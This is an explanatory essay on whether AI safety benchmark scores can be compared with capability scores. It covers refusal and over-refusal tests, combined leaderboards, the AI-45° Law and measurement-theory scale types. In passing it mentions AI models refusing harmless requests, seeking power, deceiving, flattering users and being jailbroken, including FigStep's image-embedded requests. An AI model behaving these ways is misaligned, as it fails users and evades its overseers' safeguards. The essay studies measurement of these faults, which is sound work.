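# Can safety benchmark scores be compared with capability benchmark scores?

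## What the two kinds of score are, and what comparing them claims

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring how a system does on them. Developers and outside testers run two broad kinds of benchmark on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A capability benchmark scores how well a model performs tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing code. A safety benchmark scores whether a model avoids harmful, dishonest or otherwise unwanted behaviour, such as helping someone build a weapon. Both usually yield a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, and people put them on one chart because the numbers look alike. If a model gets 90% on capability and 60% on safety, whether its safety lags behind its capability depends on what the two numbers represent and on which of several claims the person comparing them is making.

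### Items and scores

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a scoring metric. The dataset consists of items, which are single questions, prompts or tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, adds the phenomenon that the task and the metric together stand for. Measurement theorists call this phenomenon the construct, meaning the property the test's makers want to measure, as opposed to the score the test yields. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the stored one.

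The table shows one capability item beside one safety item. Both are invented, the first in the style of GSM8K and the second in the style of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| | Capability item | Safety item |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | "A baker fills 6 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 72 rolls. How many are left?" | A request for a text message that would trick a bank customer into revealing a password |
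| What earns the point | The number 18 | A reply that does not help with the request |
| How the scorer decides | A program compares the answer with a key | A second language model reads the reply and judges it |
| What the point records | The model managed to do something | The model held back from doing something |

The score is usually the share of items on which the model earned the point. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two readings of that share. A model that refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests scores 0.60. That score can describe those 100 requests, or it can estimate the model's refusal rate across the much larger population of similar requests. The estimate is more uncertain, so two models may differ clearly on the 100 requests even when it is unclear whether they differ across the population.

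For the safety item, someone also has to decide what counts as holding back. HELM Safety, a public suite of safety tests, has two language models grade each reply on a five-point rubric and averages their marks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of that suite, counts a reply as a pass only if both models give it a perfect mark. At least as many of the same replies would pass with a lower cut-off.

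A safety benchmark score looks just like a capability score on paper. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of replies that meet a yes-or-no criterion. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues still regard the two kinds of benchmark as different, because capability benchmarks describe performance while safety benchmarks apply a norm about harm. In their example, GPT-5 is plainly better than GPT-2 at coherence and knowledge, but an assessor might rate it worse on safety because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Governments' own testers draw a similar distinction. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance largely on capability evaluations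 and leaves out refusal testing and tests of behavioural tendencies as separate kinds of work.

### What safety benchmarks score

Safety benchmarks reward quite different behaviors. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected replies from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They scored each reply 1 if it did what the benchmark rewards and 0 if it didn't. On the harmful-request benchmarks, a 1 generally meant that the model refused. On OR-Bench-Hard it meant that the model answered, and on TruthfulQA it meant that the answer was true.

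The type of safety benchmark most people have in mind tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are examples. The HarmBench items in the HELM audit are 199 direct requests, 99 requests within a longer scenario, and 100 attempts to get the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Some of these tests add a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals, and report how often it works.

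Over-refusal is the opposite fault, refusing harmless requests because they look harmful. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) contributes 580 prompts, and most of the prompt types pair alarming words with an innocent meaning. An everyday example would be asking how to kill a frozen process on a computer. It also distinguishes full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, so a yes-or-no score is a simplification here too. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a pure refusal benchmark and zero on a pure over-refusal one, which is why *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biological-risk requests, calls for tests that evaluate both faults together.

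Truthfulness benchmarks reward true answers where a false one is tempting. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common human misconceptions.

Other benchmarks score behavioural tendencies, which researchers call propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do, its capability, from what it tends to do, its propensity. MACHIAVELLI puts a model into text adventure games and records how much it seeks power and causes harm. Sycophancy tests check whether a model repeats the answer its user seems to prefer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 core agent-safety benchmarks, of which 16 judge an agent's individual actions and only 3 evaluate latent dispositions, the lasting tendencies behind those actions.

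The last type scores hazardous knowledge in reverse. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) contains questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. It works like any other knowledge test, except that a model gets a lower safety score for answering more questions correctly.

The types are easy to mix up because they share labels. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, shows that metrics in the refusal family reward different behaviours: refusing harmful requests, answering safe ones, abstaining when unsure, or complying with professional ethics.

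### Oriented scores and rank correlation

Before comparing safety and capability scores, an analyst has to orient them, which means reversing scores where necessary so that higher always means safer or more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of how safety scores relate to capability, replaced the share of attacks that succeeded with the share that failed. If jailbreaks work on 40% of attempts, the oriented score is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous means, likewise defines safety as 100 minus its PropensityScore. Subtracting in this way reverses the order of the models but doesn't change the distances between their scores.

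For some tendencies, it isn't obvious whether a higher score should mean more of the tendency or less. More of a capability never hurts on a task that calls for it, but Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best on average. A reckless model chooses the chance at $500, and an over-cautious one takes the $10. A model is likely to succeed on this item only if its risk aversion is between −3 and 1 on their scale. Reporting "caution" as an oriented safety score therefore assumes that more caution is always better, which this item does not support.

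Once the scores point the same way, an analyst can ask whether two benchmarks put models in the same order. The usual tool is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It replaces each score with the model's rank, takes the difference d between a model's two ranks, and, where there are no ties, computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

for n models. Suppose five models finish first to fifth on capability, and the same five finish second, first, third, fifth and fourth on safety. The squared rank differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means identical order, −1 means reversed order, and values near 0 mean that one ranking tells little about the other. Because only ranks enter, ρ stays the same if one benchmark's scores all crowd between 0.90 and 0.95 while the other's run from 0.1 to 0.9.

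### Five claims that pass for one comparison

Two invented models will serve as the running example. Model A scores 0.90 on a capability benchmark and 0.60 on a safety benchmark, with both scores oriented. Model B scores 0.75 on each. The gap is the capability score minus the safety score, so A has a gap of 0.30 and B a gap of 0. (The average of the two scores is 0.75 for both models, so a combined league table would show them tied.)

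"Comparing safety with capability" can refer to at least five different claims. In the table, C is a capability score and S is an oriented safety score.

| Claim | In symbols | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Level: a model's safety is below its capability | S < C | A shared unit and a shared zero |
| (b) Gap: the gap is larger for A than for B | C_A − S_A > C_B − S_B | A shared unit, unless A leads on capability and trails on safety |
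| (c) Rate: safety is improving more slowly | S₂ − S₁ < C₂ − C₁ | The same tests at two dates, and a shared unit unless the scores move in opposite directions |
| (d) Rank: the two benchmarks rank models alike | ρ close to 1 | The order of many models on each test |
| (e) Intervention: a change to a model raised one score and lowered the other | S rises, C falls (or the reverse) | The same model and tests before and after, and an estimate of chance variation |

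A single paragraph of a paper can contain several of these claims. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models can apply abstract human rights to particular people's lives, reports that no model averages above 3.08 on harm (higher is safer), while the best models reach 4.41 on comprehension and 4.76 on tone. This is a level claim because it treats a 3 for harm and a 3 for comprehension as the same amount of something.

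It also names the model with the widest gap, GPT-6.1-sol, at 1.09 points. A gap claim asks for a little less than a level claim, as rearranging the terms shows:

(C_A − S_A) − (C_B − S_B) = (C_A − C_B) − (S_A − S_B)

Each bracket on the right contains scores from only one benchmark. If the safety scale started from a different zero, every safety score would shift by the same amount and the shift would cancel. A change of unit would not cancel. This doesn't matter for A and B, because A leads by 0.15 on capability and trails by 0.15 on safety, so its gap stays larger under any rescaling that keeps the order on each test. But GPT-6.1-sol is 1.06 points ahead of Kimi-K2.6 on capability and also slightly ahead on harm, so calling its gap wider depends on an assumption about how many harm points a capability point is worth.

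Rate claims have the same structure, but they compare two dates instead of two models. *HEARSAYBENCH* comes close to this by comparing models within a family. From Gemini-3-Flash to Gemini-3.1-Pro, capability rose by 0.61 and the harm average rose by 0.11, but saying that harm rose more slowly requires a common unit. From Claude-Sonnet-4.6 to Claude-Opus-4.8, capability rose by 0.71 and the harm average fell by 0.09, so the directions alone are enough to compare the changes. (Opus is also the larger product line, so these changes don't reflect time alone.) Some statements that sound like rate claims are about how much testing developers do and report, rather than about scores. An example is the finding in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) that benchmarking in this area "is not keeping up with AI advances".

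A rank claim requires neither a shared unit nor a shared zero, but it does require a fair number of models. With only A and B, ρ must be 1 or −1, and here it is −1 because the two benchmarks rank them in opposite orders. Ren and colleagues calculate a rank correlation between a general capability score and each safety benchmark across dozens of models, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) does the same for agent-safety benchmarks with up to 41 models. The correlations vary a good deal between benchmarks. None of them can support or refute the level claim, because two benchmarks could rank every model identically whether the safety scores were all lower than the capability scores or all higher.

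Intervention claims depend least on a common scale, because each score is compared only with its own earlier value. Suppose A's developer retrains it to refuse more, and its safety score rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while its capability score falls from 0.90 to 0.88. If both changes are larger than the chance variation between runs, the developer can conclude, without converting between the scales, that retraining improved the safety score and worsened the capability score. Deciding whether gaining ten points of safety was worth losing two of capability requires a value judgement that neither benchmark contains.

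### From a gap to an imbalance

The imbalance claim goes beyond all five. It is the claim that a model's safety, or the whole field's, lags behind its capability, and it is inferred from a gap, usually stated as a level claim. For model A, the argument starts from the scores 0.90 and 0.60 and adds five premises.

- P1. The two scores share a unit and a zero.
- P2. Equal scores reflect equally demanding items.
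- P3. Neither score is compressed at an end of its scale.
- P4. The safety score measures one thing, and that thing is not capability.
- P5. Equal levels are the right target.

Therefore A's safety lags behind its capability, while B, with 0.75 on each, is in balance.

P1 allows us to subtract 0.60 from 0.90 and treat the remaining 0.30 as an amount. P2 rules out that A did worse on safety only because the safety items were harder, and that B's two scores match only because one test was easier. Under P3, a step from 0.90 to 0.95 means as much as a step from 0.60 to 0.65. Without P3, a small difference in score near the ends of the scale might stand for a large difference in behaviour. P4 allows "safety" to replace "the score on this safety benchmark", and ensures that the argument does not compare capability with a second measurement of capability. P5 supplies the standard. Without it, the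 other four premises would show only that A has less safety than capability, and a reader could accept that and see nothing wrong with A.

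## How safety and capability scores are put on one axis

People compare safety with capability by merging the two scores into one number, plotting one against the other, or subtracting one from the other. Each method involves choices about scaling that can decide which model looks safer or better balanced.

### Merging the scores into one number

*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) ranks 26 language models from 14 organisations by a single number that combines safety and capability. The safety score draws on 57 datasets. The paper labels 33 as direct risky prompts and 18 as adversarial attacks, such as jailbreaks. Another 4 test whether a model sticks to its instructions when a user tries to override them, and 2 test over-refusal. If every dataset counts equally, over-refusal makes up less than 4% of the safety score. The paper gives the size and scoring method of each safety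 dataset but doesn't name the tests behind the capability score.

Li and colleagues considered three formulas for combining a capability score x with a safety score y, both between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for models A and B from the running example, and for a version of A with its capability score raised to 1 and its safety score unchanged.

| Formula | A (0.90, 0.60) | B (0.75, 0.75) | A with perfect capability (1.00, 0.60) |
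|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average: (x + y)/2 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Root mean square: √((x² + y²)/2) | 0.765 | 0.750 | 0.825 |
| Balance-encouraging: 1 − √(((1−x)² + (1−y)²)/2) | 0.708 | 0.750 | 0.717 |

The adopted formula, which encourages balance, divides a model's distance from the ideal point, where both scores are 1, by the largest possible distance and subtracts the result from 1. Model A falls short by 0.10 on capability and 0.40 on safety. The squares of these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.16, their mean is 0.085, and its square root is 0.292, so A scores 0.708. Model B falls short by 0.25 on both and scores 0.750. Squaring gives more weight to large shortfalls, so B ranks higher even though the two models have the same plain average. The root mean square of the scores themselves does the opposite and ranks A higher because its scores are more lopsided.

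The formula also reduces what a developer gains by neglecting safety. Under the plain average, A could overtake B by getting a perfect capability score while its safety score stayed at 0.60. Under the adopted formula, the same improvement would raise A's combined score only to 0.717, still below B's. From A's current position, an extra point of safety raises the combined score about four times as much as an extra point of capability.

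Li and colleagues use the result as a measurement, since they rank models by it. That requires a shortfall of 0.10 on the capability tests to count as much as the same shortfall on the safety tests. The leaderboard also samples a new subset of the safety datasets every quarter, to stop developers from training on the questions. This protects the ranking within a quarter, but a model's score could change between quarters just because the questions did.

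### The AI-45° Law

Libra's formula treats the two scores symmetrically, so the balanced models are those on the diagonal where the scores are equal. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), most of them at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, proposed such a diagonal as a principle for the whole field. They argue that capability and safety should improve at the same rate, which they draw as a 45° line on a chart of safety against capability, and they allow some departure from the line.

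The chart's "red lines" are in the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low. They mark dangers that could be catastrophic and irreversible, in five areas: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with developing weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. A "yellow line" gives early warning that a system is approaching the red lines. Models would need only basic testing before they reach the yellow line and more rigorous safeguards once they pass it.

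"Law" here means a rule that developers ought to follow. Yang and colleagues think developers are currently breaking it, with safety "lagging far behind" capability. As evidence, they point to problems with safety methods. Developers tend to add safety measures after someone finds a fault, red teaming (simulated attacks) uncovers particular weaknesses but not the full range, and people can tamper with the watermarks meant to identify AI-generated text. These problems may be good reasons to worry, but they don't give a position on the chart.

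Yang and colleagues state the law without giving either axis a unit. It can serve as what they call a "guiding principle" without units, but measuring an angle requires them. Suppose a family of models rises from 40% to 60% on both a capability test and a safety test, which makes a 45° line. If the safety testers re-marked the same replies with a stricter rubric and the scores became 30% and 40%, the line would flatten to about 27° even though the models hadn't changed.

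The law also combines a claim about rates with a claim about levels. "Improve at the same rate" is about how scores change, while the red lines depend on a model's current scores. A model family that starts at 0.50 on capability and 0.20 on safety, and gains 0.10 on both with every release, follows the same-rate rule, but every release is below the diagonal. Later sections discuss whether equal advance is the right aim.

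Yang and colleagues classify actual models on a different chart, without using benchmark scores. The chart sorts systems by the techniques behind them and by five levels of trustworthiness. For example, they place OpenAI's o1-preview at the reasoning level because it does some policy and safety checks as it reasons.

### Plotting real models against the diagonal

Others at the same laboratory, Shanghai AI Lab, did put scores on the chart. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model for text and images built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The developers fine-tuned it on examples of long reasoning, then put it through three stages of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good replies. They plotted the safety and capability scores of checkpoints, versions of the model saved during training. Over the whole process, scores improved by an average of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45%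 on seven general benchmarks.

Shanghai AI Lab concludes that safety and capability improved in tandem, "achieving the AI-45° Law". This treats a guiding picture as something a training run can achieve. If these percentages were in a common unit, safety would have improved about three and a half times as fast as capability, whereas a 45° line requires equal rates. A model that starts below the diagonal may need to climb more steeply to reach it, but showing how far below it the model started requires comparing the levels of safety and capability, not just their gains.

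SafeWork-R1's final position relative to the diagonal also depends on which safety benchmark is used. The model scores 76.1% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images. On safety benchmarks, it scores 65.3% on FLAMES and 92.0% on MM-SafetyBench. This puts it 10.8 points below the diagonal when plotted with FLAMES and 15.9 points above it with MM-SafetyBench.

The results do support the claim that training raised both scores, which counts against the view that safety training must damage capability. However, the developers trained a "safety verifier", a model that judges how safe replies are and guides the training, on data whose risk categories they had made consistent with the evaluation benchmarks. Some of the safety gain may therefore be specific to the kinds of risk those benchmarks cover.

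Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *SDEval*, applied the diagonal to 17 models that take both text and images. Their main aim was to make benchmarks harder to memorise, so they altered existing items, for instance by replacing words or moving a written request into the image. They tested models on altered items from two safety benchmarks and two capability benchmarks. They then averaged the safety scores and the capability scores separately and plotted one average against the other. Each benchmark was weighted by its number of items, so larger benchmarks counted more, whatever they tested.

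They interpret the diagonal more strictly than Yang and colleagues do, arguing that models should be on it in the long run. They think models are below it now, and say that being above it would hold back development and industrial use. They find Claude-4-Sonnet the safest model and credit Gemini-2.5-Pro with "an excellent balance between safety and capability".

This verdict is hard to reconcile with the diagonal. On the altered items, the two models scored as follows.

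| Benchmark | Claude-4-Sonnet | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MMVet (capability) | 63.5% | 76.5% |
| MMBench (capability) | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| MLLMGuard (safety, share of fully safe answers) | 51.9% | 42.5% |
| VLSBench (safety, share of safe refusals and warnings) | 44.3% | 29.9% |

Gemini scores higher than Claude on both capability tests and lower on both safety tests, so the gap between its capability and safety scores is wider than Claude's however the benchmarks are weighted. Both models score lower on safety than on capability, so Claude is closer to the diagonal. Perhaps Wang and colleagues used "balance" to mean that Gemini does reasonably well on both. That is a sensible meaning, but distance from the 45° line doesn't measure it.

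The same plot also supports the conclusion that safety is less robust than capability, because altering the test items lowers safety scores more. GPT-4o's share of fully safe answers on MLLMGuard fell from 40.4% to 24.7%, while its MMVet score fell only from 68.8% to 67.5%. But a larger drop in safety should be expected, given how the alterations were selected. Wang and colleagues tried a range of them on MLLMGuard, selected two that had lowered safety scores particularly strongly, and then used the same two on the capability tests. One of the two, FigStep, is a known jailbreak that puts the request into an image. A fairer test would also include alterations selected for how much they lower capability scores.

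### Scatter plots in risk reports

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) evaluates 18 models for seven kinds of severe risk. For cyber offence, it plots a capability score against a safety score taken from CyBench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. In each exercise, a model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The safety score is 1 minus the share of exercises solved. DeepSeek-R1 solved the most, 25%, so it gets the lowest safety score, 0.75. Llama-3.1-8B solved none and gets a perfect 1.00. The difference between their safety scores comes from ten exercises, and each model attempted each exercise once.

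The authors scaled the other axis in a different way. Half of the capability score comes from general benchmarks and half from tests of cybersecurity knowledge and IT operations. Before averaging, they rescaled every benchmark with the formula

(model's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

where the lowest and highest are taken from the models in the study. On HumanEval, a programming test, Llama-3.1-70B solved 78.7% of the problems. The lowest score was 72.0% and the highest 98.2%, so its rescaled score is only 0.26.

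A capability score on this scale describes a model's standing among the models tested, so it can change when other models are added. On GAIA, a test of practical assistant tasks, scores ranged from 4.9% to 61.2%. Claude-3.7-Sonnet scored 60.0%, which gives a rescaled score of 0.98. If a new model scored 100%, Claude's rescaled score would drop to 0.58, but its safety score would stay the same because only the capability axis is rescaled. A diagonal on this chart would therefore separate balanced from unbalanced models differently each time someone added a stronger model.

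Shanghai AI Lab's main finding, that more capable models have lower safety scores, doesn't depend on a diagonal. The lab calls this an "inherent trade-off" and observes that risk becomes measurable only above a certain level of capability. Its best evidence is that Qwen-3-32B solved 5% of the hacking exercises with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 17.5% with it switched on. But the "safety score" here is an inverted hacking score, so a model that solves more exercises is rated less safe. Policymakers should care that hacking skill grows with general skill, but this isn't evidence that more capable models behave worse.

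The report cites the AI-45° Law as its guide, but it judges risk by thresholds derived from threat scenarios, not by a model's distance from the 45° line. The scenarios specify who might misuse a model, in what setting, and with what abilities. Red lines are intolerable thresholds, and yellow lines are early warnings. None of the models had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that gives models a capability score and a safety score in each of four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its first report covered models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

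The platform tracks its scores over time as measurements. The 2025 report found that the highest Risk Index value had risen over the previous year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. It also found that reasoning models scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. Percentage rises in the index are meaningful only if zero means no risk.

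The Risk Pareto Frontier, another of the platform's tools, assumes much less. It is the set of models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. Between the running example's two models, A is on the frontier and B isn't, because A is more capable and less safe. The frontier needs no common unit because only the order on each axis matters. But it often can't rank two models, because both can be on it if one is more capable and safer than the other.

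Concordia and Libra also disagree about how to count capability. If two models are equally safe, Libra ranks the more capable one higher, while that model counts as the greater risk on Concordia's frontier. Both approaches suit their purposes, since Libra is ranking products and Concordia is watching for dangerous abilities. Concordia also reports CyBench results as a measure of capability, while Shanghai AI Lab subtracts the same kind of result from 1 and reports it as a measure of safety.

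### Subtracting a harm rating from a capability rating

*HEARSAYBENCH*, which tests advice to people who mostly can't exercise their formal rights in practice, appears to have the strongest case for subtracting a safety score from a capability score. One language model rates every reply from 1 to 5 on each dimension, and higher is always better, including on harm. GPT-6.1-sol's gap of 1.09 is its capability rating of 4.17 minus its harm rating of 3.08.

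"Capability" here is a term borrowed from the economist Amartya Sen, and means whether the user could carry out the advice, given the law, their money and the people who have power over them. The gap is therefore the difference between how feasible the advice is and how safe it is to follow, and is a poor measure of general ability.

The judge also applies different standards to the two ratings. For capability, it lists the constraints a careful reader could infer from the user's message and marks the reply down only for conflicts with those. For harm, it treats the full hidden background as true. Suppose a model suggests going to the police when the background shows that they would detain the user, but nothing in the message hints at this. The judge can lower the harm rating but should leave the capability rating alone. This difference is reasonable because bad advice can endanger someone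 whether or not the danger was foreseeable, but some of the gap between the ratings may come from the stricter marking of harm.

A narrow gap between capability and harm scores isn't a good guide to safe advice either. GPT-6.1-sol has the widest gap but also the highest harm rating, which makes it the safest of the 15 models on this test. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 has nearly equal scores, 2.92 for capability and 2.95 for harm, but its advice is less safe. The four weakest models score higher on harm than on capability, probably because they say less and so recommend fewer dangerous things. The paper comments that "safety of that kind is not a target".

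They report another gap, between how caring a reply sounds and how safe it is, and call it "paper empathy". Across the models, this gap has a correlation of 0.96 with overall performance, partly because the tone rating is one of the four ratings in the overall score. The tone ratings also cover more than twice the range of the harm ratings (2.13 to 4.76, compared with 1.91 to 3.08), so the difference between them will tend to grow as models improve. That difference doesn't show whether the harm ratings cover less of the scale because models have made less progress on safety or because the rubric limits them. For example, a reply that presents a dangerous institution as safe can get at most 2 for physical harm.

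### The reasons for combining the scores

The main reason practitioners give for combining the scores is incentives. Leaderboards influence what developers work on, and most rank models by capability. Li and colleagues argue that this neglect of safety has produced models, especially open-source ones, that excel on performance metrics but fall short on bias, misinformation and harmful replies. A separate safety leaderboard wouldn't fix the problem if developers and customers looked only at the capability leaderboard. With a combined score, a developer can't reach the top without attending to safety.

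Concordia's reasons have more to do with oversight. Developers' assessments of their own models lack a common standard and outside verification, and one-off tests by third parties don't show change over time. Policymakers need to know whether risks are growing and where safeguards are weakest. Showing capability and safety together helps them because a weak safeguard matters more on a model that can do more damage.

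A simple picture also makes an abstract worry easy to grasp. Yang and colleagues say that the diagonal lets them illustrate red lines "more clearly". Someone with no technical background can see that a point in the lower right represents a powerful system with poor safeguards.

*HEARSAYBENCH* responds to a similar concern in the opposite way, by leaving harm out of its overall score. If harm were included, a fluent reply could make up for unsafe advice. Libra's formula reduces this kind of compensation but does not eliminate it, as A's small gain from perfect capability shows. If some failures are so bad that no amount of capability should offset them, it is better to report safety separately or set a minimum safety score.

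The incentive argument is the strongest of these, but it only partly avoids the problem of units. A scoring rule can encourage good behaviour without measuring anything precisely. However, Libra's formula gives developers more reason to improve whichever score is lower, and that depends on the tests. Suppose the leaderboard switched to harder capability tests and both models' capability scores fell by 0.30. Model A would then score 0.60 on both capability and safety, for a combined score of 0.600. Model B would score 0.45 on capability and 0.75 on safety, for a combined score of 0.573. A would overtake B, and the formula would no longer give A's developer a reason to put safety first, while B's developer would have more reason to work on capability. Changing the safety tests could have the reverse effect, and about a third of Libra's safety tasks already have average scores above 0.9.

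## What arithmetic a score allows

Changing the tests can change which of two models leads a combined ranking. Expressing the safety results on a different scale can also change the leader, even if the tests, the models and their replies stay the same. P1, the premise that safety and capability scores share a unit and a zero, excludes this possibility because it implies that the reported percentages are the one right scale. Measurement theory, the study of what numbers can represent, offers a way to check whether they are.

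### Scale types and meaningful statements

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee whether anyone could measure human sensation. After seven years of debate, its 19 members disagreed, mainly over what "measurement" meant. Their test case was a loudness scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to devise. Stevens responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), proposing that any rule for assigning numerals to things counts as measurement, and that the useful question is what kind of scale the rule produces.

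| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Any exchange of labels | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | A new unit and a new zero: x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | All of this, and ratios | A new unit: x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Weight |

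Measurement theorists call a change to a scale's values an admissible transformation if it preserves all the information in the scale. Stevens also gave a quick test for interval scales. If a scale is still as useful after someone squares or cubes its values, it isn't an interval scale.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, used this classification to define a meaningful numerical statement as one whose truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of its numbers. Suppose yesterday's high was 100°F and today's is 110°F. The ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, with a ratio of 1.15, so "10% hotter" isn't meaningful. If the highs on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99°F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, so that comparison is meaningful.

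The criterion applies to whole statements, so it doesn't ban any particular operation. It is meaningful to say that January was warmer on average than February, even though calculating the averages requires adding temperatures. But it isn't meaningful to say that two days' temperatures add up to more than a third day's. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a handbook chapter on educational testing, names Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky among those who later developed the theory.

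*Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (Suppes, 1959) gives an example similar to the problem with benchmarks. A psychologist has a test that only ranks people, and divides each score by the person's age. A 7-year-old scores 3 and a 12-year-old scores 7, which gives 0.43 and 0.58, so the older child comes out ahead. Changing the 3 to a 6 keeps the children in the same order on the test, but the younger child's result becomes 0.86 and the comparison reverses. This happens even though age has a well-defined unit. Similarly, even a perfect capability scale wouldn't make a comparison with a safety scale valid if the safety scale only ranked models.

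### Counting passes and measuring safety

Model A from the running example scores 0.90 on capability and 0.60 on safety. These scores are exact as counts of items passed. Suppes and Zinnes call counting an absolute scale because it leaves no unit or zero to choose (Stevens put it among the ratio scales). It is therefore meaningful to say that A passed 90% of the capability items and 60% of the safety items, and that its pass rate was 30 percentage points higher on the capability items. The same holds for A's expected pass rates across the larger population of similar items, because those rates are probabilities, which Suppes also treats as absolute.

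On this reading P1 is true, but it gives little support to the imbalance claim, that A has less safety than capability. That claim depends on treating the percentages as measurements of two constructs. Subtracting them then requires equal steps in the pass rate to represent equal steps in the construct, and counting passes doesn't establish that. A model might go from refusing 50 of 100 harmful requests to refusing 60 by learning to recognise one common scam. There is no obvious reason to think the next ten refusals would add the same amount of safety.

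Research on human tests gives some reason to doubt that the share of correct answers is a fixed scale of skill. *Measuring Knowledge*, a working paper in economics, used data from an early-childhood programme that recorded what children knew about narrowly defined skills. Children with comparable detailed knowledge had different scores on the usual broad measures, which should not happen if the scale is fixed.

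A percentage may still rank models correctly by safety. If only the ranking is meaningful, the safety scores could be replaced with any other numbers that keep the same order, and a claim about safety must hold for every such replacement.

### Rescaling models A and B

Taking the square root or the tenth root of every safety score does not change the models' safety ranking. The table shows the effect on models A and B when their capability scores stay at 0.90 and 0.75. The combined score uses Libra-Leaderboard's formula, which rewards closeness to perfect scores on both safety and capability.

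| | Reported safety scores | Square roots | Tenth roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: A, B | 0.60, 0.75 | 0.775, 0.866 | 0.950, 0.972 |
| Gap: A, B | 0.30, 0 | 0.13, −0.12 | −0.05, −0.22 |
| Combined score: A, B | 0.708, 0.750 | 0.826, 0.799 | 0.921, 0.822 |

B leads on the reported scores, but A leads if the safety scores are replaced by their square roots. Using tenth roots instead also moves A's safety score from below its capability score to slightly above it. B's two scores, which were equal as reported, are then further apart than A's.

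An ordinary choice of test design could have the same effect as these roots. Suppose the safety benchmark makes two attempts to get help with each harmful request, and a model earns the point only by withholding help both times. If all requests are equally hard to resist and the attempts are independent, a model that withholds help on a share p of single attempts will score p². A's 0.60 would then correspond to withholding help on 77.5% of single attempts. With ten attempts per request, it would correspond to 95%. The score and the single-attempt rate are both exact counts, and it isn't clear which should be called "safety".

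Claims about rates of improvement can reverse too. Suppose a family of models improves over a year from 0.50 to 0.62 on capability and from 0.60 to 0.70 on safety. Safety seems to have improved more slowly, by 0.10 compared with 0.12. If the testers had required models to hold back twice, the safety scores would have been 0.36 and 0.49, and safety would seem to have improved faster, by 0.13. The same arithmetic applies to the gaps between two models when one leads on both tests.

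### Conclusions that depend only on order

If one model scores higher than another on both tests, it dominates the other, and no order-preserving change to the scores can alter that. Libra's formula always ranks the dominant model higher, however an analyst stretches the two scales between 0 and 1. Dominance can settle many comparisons when the two tests rank models similarly. In the earlier example of five models with a rank correlation of 0.8, one model dominates the other in eight of the ten pairs. Dominance can't settle the comparison between A and B, because each leads on one test.

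Dominance has to hold on each benchmark separately, because averaging several benchmarks can make the ranking depend on the choice of scale again. A model that scores 0.90 and 0.30 on two safety benchmarks averages 0.60, ahead of a model that scores 0.58 on both. If each score is replaced by its square root, the averages become 0.75 and 0.76, and the order reverses. The same could happen within any safety score that pools dozens of datasets.

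Rank correlations also meet Suppes and Zinnes's criterion, although Stevens thought they required an interval scale because they treat neighbouring ranks as equally spaced.

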